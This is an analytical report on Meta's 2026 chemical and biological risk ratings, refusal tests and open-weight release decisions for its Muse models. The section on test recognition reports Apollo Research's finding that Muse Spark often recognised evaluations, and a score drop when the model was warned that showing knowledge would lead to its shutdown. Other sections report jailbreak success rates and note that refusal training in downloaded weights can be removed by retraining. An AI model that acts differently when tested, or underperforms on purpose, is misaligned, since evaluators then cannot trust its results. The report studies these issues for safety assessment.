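### From the scores to the rating

Meta based its judgment that Muse Spark was high risk on all the results together rather than on any one score. It concluded that it could not rule out a substantial contribution to one or more threat scenarios if it released the model without safeguards. It pointed to the scores above the expert baselines and to the bottleneck results.

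For Muse Spark, Meta assumed the model might be dangerous unless the tests showed otherwise. This reverses the burden of proof from 2024, when a finding of no significant uplift counted in favour of releasing Llama. The difference matters most when a test is weak, because an inconclusive result now leaves the model rated high risk.

Meta described the finding inconsistently. It wrote in different passages that it "cannot rule out" a substantial contribution, that Muse Spark was "likely reaching" the high level, and that the model was "demonstrating capabilities to substantially contribute" to threat scenarios. The evidence best supports the first description, because nobody measured how much the model would help a person. The same requirement for safeguards applies under all three.

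Meta based the rating on CB 1 and CB 2, the outcomes in which known types of weapon spread to more people. It thought Muse Spark might pose similar risks for CB 3, the development of novel biological weapons. But it postponed a full assessment of CB 3 until a future deployment made one necessary, because Muse Spark was available only in Meta's own products, where outside developers couldn't connect it to specialist software.

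A small percentage of users had access to early versions before the final assessment. Meta says it ran preliminary tests on those versions first and switched on the chemical and biological safeguards.

### Safeguards and refusals

Meta says its protections include filtering the training data, safety training, and controls in the finished product. Meta AI is supposed to refuse dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons. Meta also says it has ways to deter people who keep trying, and that it monitors users' activity over long periods, which could reveal a pattern that no single question would. It withheld the details of these measures because publishing them could help people evade them. That is a fair reason, but it means outsiders can judge only the refusals.

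The table shows how often each system refused requests that Meta or SecureBio considered dangerous. The last two rows use the VCT and HPCT questions that SecureBio had marked as ones a model should refuse.

| Refusal test | Meta AI | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioTIER (501 requests about biology) | 98.0% | 95.4% | 74.7% | 61.5% |
| Meta's own test on chemical agents | 99.4% | 97.6% | 88.4% | 96.6% |
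| VCT (63 questions) | 86.7% | 47.6% | 8.6% | 2.2% |
| HPCT (87 questions) | 94.3% | 73.6% | 9.8% | 4.0% |

Meta AI did not refuse about 10 of the 501 BioTIER requests, or about 2%, far below the 20% that Meta's policy allows in its illustrative example. Refusal rates averaged across several languages were almost the same, at 97.8% for BioTIER and 99.2% for chemical agents.

Meta calls these refusal rates state of the art, but the comparison favours its own product. Meta tested Meta AI with all its protections but tested the rival models through their developer interfaces, so any extra protections in the rivals' consumer apps didn't count. The results are good evidence that Meta AI refuses most dangerous requests, but weaker evidence that it does so more often than rival assistants.

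The VCT and HPCT rows show how the safeguards are meant to work. Muse Spark can answer many of these questions, but Meta AI declines nearly all of those that SecureBio marked. A virologist with a legitimate question may get the same refusal. Meta's summary of wrongly refused requests gives rates for hacking and general topics but not for biology. Meta wrote that it may later offer verified researchers access to some of the restricted capabilities.

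Meta also tried five standard attacks designed to get around refusals. Meta AI still refused 92.6% to 99.2% of the BioTIER requests, depending on the attack, while the example in Meta's policy requires only 40%. But each attack was a fixed text that the testers applied to every request in the same way, so these results don't cover a person who reads a refusal and then tries something else.

Another of Meta's tests covered all kinds of prohibited content and used automated attackers that adapted over several turns of conversation. They succeeded against Muse Spark 44.6% of the time, more often than against Claude Opus 4.6 (31.7%) or GPT-5.4 (37.6%) but much less often than against Gemini 3.1 Pro (81.7%). The test wasn't specific to weapons and left out Meta AI's added protections, so these rates don't measure the chance of getting help with a biological weapon. Meta plans to add more attacks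 to its chemical and biological tests and to look into adaptive ones.

The rating of moderate or lower therefore depends on refusal rates and on safeguards that Meta hasn't described. Meta didn't report results for the bottleneck tasks on Meta AI with its safeguards switched on. Those results would show how much useful help still gets through, which is closer to what the rating is about.

### Could Muse Spark have recognized the tests?

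Test scores are misleading if a model behaves differently during a test than in normal use. Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, found that Muse Spark showed signs of recognizing tests more often than any other model it had examined. However, Apollo tested the model's conduct, not its knowledge of chemistry or biology.

Meta searched the model's written reasoning on the chemical and biological tests for such signs. It found suspicion in at most 2.1% of answers on any capability test and in none on the refusal tests. Meta also told the model that showing too much biological knowledge would lead to its shutdown, but did not instruct it to do badly. Scores fell by about 4 points on average under the strongest version of this warning, and the drop was statistically significant on two of six tests.

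If Muse Spark had held back during the capability tests, its real abilities would be greater than the results showed, but Meta had already rated it high. Recognizing that it was being tested would matter more in the refusal tests, because a model that refuses more in tests than in normal use would make the safeguards look better than they are. Meta found no sign of this, although a model can react to a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. The published figures also don't cover the bottleneck tasks.

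### What Meta gained and lost by testing without people

Meta describes no human uplift study for Muse Spark. Its policy makes such studies optional, and Meta probably didn't run one, since it would have had every reason to include the result. It probably had the expertise, because the firms it consulted included Deloitte, which had graded the plans in Anthropic's human trial.

Tests without human participants are much faster. Meta published results for three versions of Muse Spark between late April and early July 2026, a period not much longer than the eight weeks of laboratory work in the trial by Hong and colleagues. Meta could also run the same questions on rival models, whereas a human study would have needed a new group of participants for each model.

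Meta also disclosed far more than it had about the Llama study. It reported the number of bottleneck tasks, the cutoffs and the version of the model. It also gave separate results for different stages of an attack, whereas in 2024 it merged them into one score. Among the biological tasks, for example, Muse Spark reached the 50% mark on both acquisition tasks but on only 4 of the 11 production tasks. Meta could have published similar details about the Llama study, so the improvement comes from its new reporting rules as well as from the type of test.

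But these tests can't measure uplift, because they have no control condition. Meta would give the model's help with a task the same label, "possibly enabling", whether a novice with a search engine would have done almost as well or made no progress. The expert baselines don't solve this, because they compare the model with specialists. Measuring uplift requires comparing people who have the model with people who don't.

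The tests also don't measure what people do with an answer. The trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that a model's strength on written questions doesn't necessarily help novices in the laboratory. But a person can ask follow-up questions, whereas Meta's bottleneck tests graded standalone written procedures.

These gaps matter less for the high rating before safeguards than for the moderate rating after them. Strong scores are enough to justify caution, and a human study could only have shown that the high rating was unnecessary. Once Meta had added safeguards, it could have tested directly whether the remaining risk was moderate by giving one group of novices the internet and another the internet plus the protected Meta AI, then comparing their plans.

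### Muse Spark 1.1

In June 2026, Meta released a version of Muse Spark that reasons for longer and coordinates several copies of the model. According to Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026), the new version did better on most of the dual-use tests that Meta repeated, and Meta kept both ratings. Its refusal rate on BioTIER was 95.4%, down from 98.0%, which means the number of requests it failed to refuse rose from about 10 to about 23.

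The next version, released in July, was a bigger change because Meta also offered it to outside developers, who could write their own instructions for the model and connect it to their own tools. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) again concludes that Meta could not rule out high risk before safeguards, and that the risk with safeguards was moderate or lower. Muse Spark 1.1 scored 52.0% on the VCT and 61.9% on the HPCT, up from 49.7% and 55.7%. Its average on BioDesign Tools was 55.2, compared with 39.2 for the original model in the same set of results. Some of the gains may come from Meta's use of a helpful-only version for all the new capability scores.

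Refusal rates remained high, at 97.7% on BioTIER and 99.8% for chemical agents. Meta measured these rates on the deployed system. It said it had added safeguards for developers' access but did not describe them. In these tests, Meta again used fixed attacks against the refusals.

Meta published no new bottleneck scores for Muse Spark 1.1. This omission is significant because Meta had warned in April that its scores without tools were only a lower bound, and developers could now supply the tools. Meta didn't need new scores to justify the model's existing high rating, but they could have shown whether it was getting closer to critical or needed stronger safeguards. Developers' access was also the kind of change that might have triggered the postponed assessment of novel biological weapons, yet in July Meta still tied its high rating only to CB 1 and CB 2.

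## Has chemical and biological risk led Meta to withhold a model?

Meta has kept the weights of several models private since April 2026, and its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, has given biological risk as a reason for doing so with Muse Spark. But people could still use these models through Meta's services. Meta isn't known to have withheld all public access to a model because it might help with a chemical or biological attack.

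### The record with Llama

Meta isn't known to have stopped any release because of chemical or biological risk, though it assessed Llama 3.1, 3.2, 3.3 and 4 for these risks in some form. It did hold back Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, but The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025 that this was because engineers were struggling to improve it enough.

That record would look the same whether Meta had tested carefully and found nothing dangerous enough to withhold, or had settled on open release as its strategy and would have published the models whatever the tests found. To tell which was true, outsiders needed to see what Meta would do with a model it judged dangerous.

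On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in April 2024, Zuckerberg said he was inclined to release models openly but hadn't committed to releasing all of them. He said Meta wouldn't open a model if its abilities had changed so much that releasing it seemed irresponsible. In *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, the essay he published alongside Llama 3.1 that July, he mostly argued for release. He wrote that judgments of harm should start with whether a model helps more than information anyone can quickly find online, which is close to the comparison in Meta's uplift study. He also wrote that Meta's business wasn't selling access to models, so giving them away didn't undercut its revenue.

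A year later, in *Personal Superintelligence* (July 2025), he was more cautious, writing that Meta would need to be careful about what it chose to open. On a call with investors the same day, he mentioned safety again but also wondered whether sharing very large models would mainly help competitors. So about eight months before Muse Spark appeared, he had given both a safety and a commercial reason for closing models.

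### The decision on Muse Spark

Meta launched Muse Spark on 8 April 2026 without publishing its weights. Zuckerberg promised at the time that the Muse family would include new open source models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

Wang discussed the decision on 4 June at a Bloomberg conference in San Francisco. Observer's *Alexandr Wang Defends Meta’s Muse Spark as an ‘Appetizer’* (2026) reports that the model had triggered internal alerts during development, including some about biological risk. Wang said a company has many ways to reduce such risks when it launches a model in a product, but "it's much harder to do that when you open-source the model".

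Financial Express' *Alexandr Wang says Meta will offer AI health to get an edge* reports that the biological findings led directly to the decision to keep Muse Spark closed. It doesn't quote Wang to support this, and notes that he didn't describe the hazards. Observer's milder account, that the closure "also reflects safety concerns", is safer to rely on.

Five weeks before Wang cited the concern, Meta had published its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, which rated the model's risk as high before safeguards were applied. In the report, Meta accepted the remaining risk of using the model "within Meta AI", its own assistant. That conclusion doesn't cover a downloaded copy, which would lack the assistant's added protections.

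Withholding a model's weights is a much smaller step than withholding the model. Anyone with access to Meta AI could use Muse Spark from the day it launched, and in July Meta offered an updated version to outside developers. By keeping the weights, Meta prevented the public from running Muse Spark without supervision or retraining it. That is sensible if the model's safeguards work, because ordinary users get the benefits and attackers get refusals, but if the safeguards fail, attackers can get help from the hosted model without having the weights.

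### Safety reasons and business reasons

The safety explanation is consistent with Meta's rules. Meta rated Muse Spark's risk as high before safeguards. Under its policy, it could then publish the weights only if its safeguards would withstand people retraining the model, which it hadn't tested. Releasing the weights in April would therefore have been very hard to reconcile with the policy. But Meta published that policy the same month, when it presumably already knew what it planned to do with Muse Spark, so its compliance isn't independent evidence of its motives.

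Wang acknowledged to the conference that Muse Spark was "not at the tier of the leading frontier models", which slightly supports the safety explanation. A company whose model is behind its rivals' loses less by releasing it openly, and Meta could have used an open release to win back developers after the poor reception of Llama 4.

The business explanation is at least as strong. *Life After Llama* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes Meta as investing in what its own products needed most, such as answering health questions. Meta was also giving selected customers private preview access to the model, which positioned it to compete with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for business customers. Selling access is harder when the weights are public, because any company with enough processors can sell access to the same model. Zuckerberg's 2024 argument that openness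 cost Meta nothing because it didn't sell access therefore no longer held. Meta also had more spending to justify. Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, reported that the company had spent billions of dollars on the unit that built the model, and Observer put its planned capital spending for 2026 at $125 billion to $145 billion, up from $72.2 billion the year before.

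Meta's hope of openly releasing later versions also fits poorly with the safety explanation. Later versions are usually more capable, so if Muse Spark was too capable in biology to release openly, its successors would normally be even harder to release. The hope makes sense if Meta expected to develop safeguards that survive retraining, or if it expected to have a better product to sell by then.

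Both motives were probably real. The high rating was enough under Meta's rules to keep the weights private, but the company's commercial plans would probably have led to the same decision without it, so Muse Spark doesn't settle the doubt about Llama. It shows that Meta will keep weights private when safety and business reasons both favor doing so. A better test would be a dangerous model that Meta had strong business reasons to publish.

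Much of the criticism at the time came from people who wanted the weights. *Life After Llama* called the change a significant loss for developers, many of whom had built projects on Llama. The software engineer Addy Osmani wrote that he understood the decision but hoped Meta would revisit it. The website Intelligibberish called the closure a betrayal because openness had been Meta's strongest argument for trusting it with AI. None of these complaints addressed whether an open Muse Spark would have helped an attacker.

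### Muse Glimmer

In August 2026, Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters that can run on a single high-end graphics card. Meta built it by distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* identifies the larger model as Muse Spark, whose weights Meta had withheld.

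That could have made some of Muse Spark's dangerous knowledge public, so Glimmer's own results matter. They appear in Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, a copy of Meta's model card. Meta considered Glimmer too weak to count as frontier AI under its policy but assessed it anyway, "as a matter of prudence". Because Glimmer was weaker than Muse Spark, Meta used Muse Spark's ratings to infer that Glimmer's were moderate or lower for hacking and loss of control. Muse Spark's rating for chemical and biological risk was high before safeguards, so Meta couldn't make the same inference there and ran tests. The table compares Glimmer's scores (in percent) with those of two open models of similar size, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen, and a much larger one, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

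| Test | Muse Glimmer | Gemma4-31B | Qwen3.6-27B | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 41.5 | 50.6 | 45.9 | 58.9 |
| Human Pathogens Capabilities Test | 52.3 | 54.0 | 48.7 | 59.6 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 37.0 | 43.5 | 33.7 | 48.0 |
| Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, biology | 86.5 | 85.9 | 84.8 | 89.1 |
| Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, chemistry | 75.2 | 80.5 | 74.8 | 84.2 |
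| ProtocolQA | 80.2 | 75.8 | 69.1 | 81.9 |

Glimmer led its size class on two tests and came last on one, so distillation from Muse Spark doesn't seem to have made it unusually knowledgeable about weapons. Meta concluded that Glimmer was "unlikely to materially enable new threats upon release", because people could already download more capable models. Meta also ran the bottleneck tests it had used for Muse Spark, and these gave a rating of moderate or lower.

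Most of this is convincing, but the card leaves two gaps. Meta cited scores above the expert baselines when it rated Muse Spark high, yet Glimmer was also among the 13 open models that beat typical expert biologists in the tests for the Beam report. Meta must therefore have relied heavily on the bottleneck tests to separate a moderate model from a high one, and it didn't include Glimmer's scores on those tests in the card.

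Meta also did not describe any test of a retrained copy of Glimmer, although in its policy it promises to train models in the dangerous subjects before publishing their weights. Meta can argue that this promise covers only frontier models. Retraining is an expected use, since Meta lists the full-precision weights as suitable for "fine-tuning and research". The comparison with Kimi K3 is somewhat reassuring, because someone training a model for an attack would do better to start with a stronger one.

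### Muse Wonder and Muse Spark Open

When Meta released Glimmer, it also planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, which Rigsby's *Meta Expands Its Open-Weight AI Push* described as its latest model. By September, Meta had Muse Spark 1.3 but hadn't decided whether to publish its weights. On 12 October, it launched the more capable Muse Wonder and kept the weights private. Meta couldn't rule out that this model would be high risk without safeguards, either. Three days after the launch, it published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters. This model is based on Muse Spark 1.2, according to SiliconANGLE, as relayed by the news site Arab48.

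Wang then said that "because of both safety and capabilities" Meta would generally not open-source its most powerful models, though it would keep releasing good open ones (Constantin, 2026, *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed*).

| Model | Release | Weights | Chemical and biological rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | Closed | High before safeguards, moderate or lower with them |
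| Muse Spark 1.1 | July 2026 | Closed | High not ruled out before safeguards, moderate or lower with them |
| Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | Open | Moderate or lower |
| Muse Wonder | October 2026 | Closed | High not ruled out before safeguards |
| Muse Spark Open | October 2026 | Open | None published by mid-October |

Until October, either safety or sales would have led a company to keep the strongest models closed, which were also the ones with high risk ratings, and to release the small one openly. Muse Spark Open is harder to explain on safety grounds alone, because Meta hadn't been able to rule out high risk for Muse Spark 1.1, and version 1.2 was presumably at least as capable.

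Wang's rule also depends on whether Meta has a stronger model, which doesn't affect how much help a model gives an attacker. If Muse Spark 1.2 could help a novice plan an attack on 11 October, it could help just as much on 15 October, after Wonder had replaced it as Meta's strongest model. The rule protects what Meta sells. It also limits danger to some extent, because the strongest model is usually the most dangerous, but the level of danger it allows rises each time Meta builds a stronger one.

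Wang's remarks in June don't strictly contradict the release, because he said only that the risks of an open model are much harder to reduce, and Meta may have managed it since. Mint reports that Muse Spark Open met release criteria that Meta derived from its Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. If Meta still considered the model high risk before safeguards, it must believe that the safeguards hold up on copies it doesn't control. If it considered the model moderate risk even without safeguards, it had changed its view since July, perhaps because it had removed some dangerous knowledge or because better open models had appeared. Either position needs evidence that Meta hadn't published when it released the weights.

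In September, Zuckerberg told the Sources podcast that it was "quite dangerous" for rivals to train more advanced models and then not release them. Constantin considers this close to the opposite of Wang's position. The two positions may be compatible if Zuckerberg meant companies that keep a model entirely to themselves, since Meta sells access to Wonder. But if he meant that the public should be able to have its own copies of the most advanced systems, his criticism also applies to Meta's policy on Wonder.

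Constantin also points to the EU's AI Act, which exempts free and open models from some documentation duties unless they pose a systemic risk. The exemption gives Meta a reason to open a model below the systemic-risk level, but no reason to close a stronger one, because a closed model doesn't get the exemption either. It therefore does little to explain why Wonder stayed private.

### What is left of the safeguards after a download?

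Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training for use outside its own services, and ETV Bharat's *Meta Unveils New Open-Weight AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026) quotes Meta's claim that the model has "strong safeguards". The downloaded model keeps its refusal training, but users can undo it. If Meta left dangerous material out of the training data, as it said it did for the original Muse Spark, a user would have to find that material and train the model on it, which is harder than removing refusals.

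The protections on Meta's servers don't apply when the model runs elsewhere. Other companies that host it, such as Groq and Together AI, can add their own controls, but an attacker can avoid these by running the model privately.

Running Muse Spark Open privately takes less equipment than its size suggests. Meta optimized the model for a pair of Apple's Mac Studio desktop computers, which together can have up to a terabyte of memory. The weights take up about 816 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. Retraining the model would take far more equipment, but only one group would have to do it and share the result.

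So the most useful evidence would be a test of a deliberately retrained copy. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes research on safeguards for open models as limited, and treats testing after modification as a problem developers still have to solve. Meta's policy commits it to such a test for frontier models, and it may have run one, but accounts of the launch mention only the extra training and the release criteria.

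OpenAI published a result of this kind when it released its own open-weight models in August 2025. The *gpt-oss model card* reports that the larger model, as released, didn't reach OpenAI's threshold for high capability in biology and chemistry. OpenAI then trained a copy in the dangerous subjects, as a capable attacker might, and reported that this copy didn't reach the threshold either. It also concluded that the release wouldn't significantly advance what open models could do in biology, because existing ones came close to the retrained copy. OpenAI was evaluating its own models, and its testers may have missed something. But readers know what it tried and what it concluded, which is more than they can yet learn about Muse Spark Open.

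Meta has promised a timely report on each frontier release, which should include Muse Spark Open. No report on it appears to have come out by 16 October, the day after the release, but that is too soon to say Meta has broken its promise. Meta took 20 days to publish its report on Muse Spark. The same interval would put this one in early November, well after people could download the weights.

### The argument from Chinese models

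Supporters' main argument for the release is competition with China. Chinese companies have dominated open-weight AI for the past couple of years, and Wang expects most of the world's AI to run on open models, which he thinks should be American. Zuckerberg had made a similar case in an August essay. Constellation Research quotes him as writing that the United States and its allies should lead the open source ecosystem, and that foreign labs have an advantage because American ones face more restrictions on training data.

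This argument is mainly about influence, but its safety version is the marginal-risk defence with Chinese models as the baseline. The published scores partly support it. Kimi K3 beat the original Muse Spark on three of the six tests in the Glimmer table and lost on the other three. Muse Spark Open isn't clearly ahead of Kimi K3 in general ability either. Arab48 reports that in Meta's own comparison, Muse Spark Open scored 76.4 on a coding test and Kimi K3 scored 85, though Muse Spark Open did better on a test of choosing and using tools.

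Coding scores are weak evidence about biology, however, and two models with similar scores at release may differ after retraining. Muse Spark Open is also available through Apple's desktop computers and the main American cloud services, which a rival might not be. TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* reports that Wang even expects developers in China to use it. If many people prefer it to Kimi K3, which was already available, the two aren't perfect substitutes, and Muse Spark Open may add more risk than the scores suggest.

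In April, one open-weight model had already done almost as well as Muse Spark on the bottleneck tasks, so Meta could have made the same argument for publishing Muse Spark when it kept the model closed. If equivalent open models make a release acceptable, biological risk was a weak reason for keeping Muse Spark closed. Otherwise, Meta needs a different justification for Muse Spark Open, such as safeguards that survive retraining.
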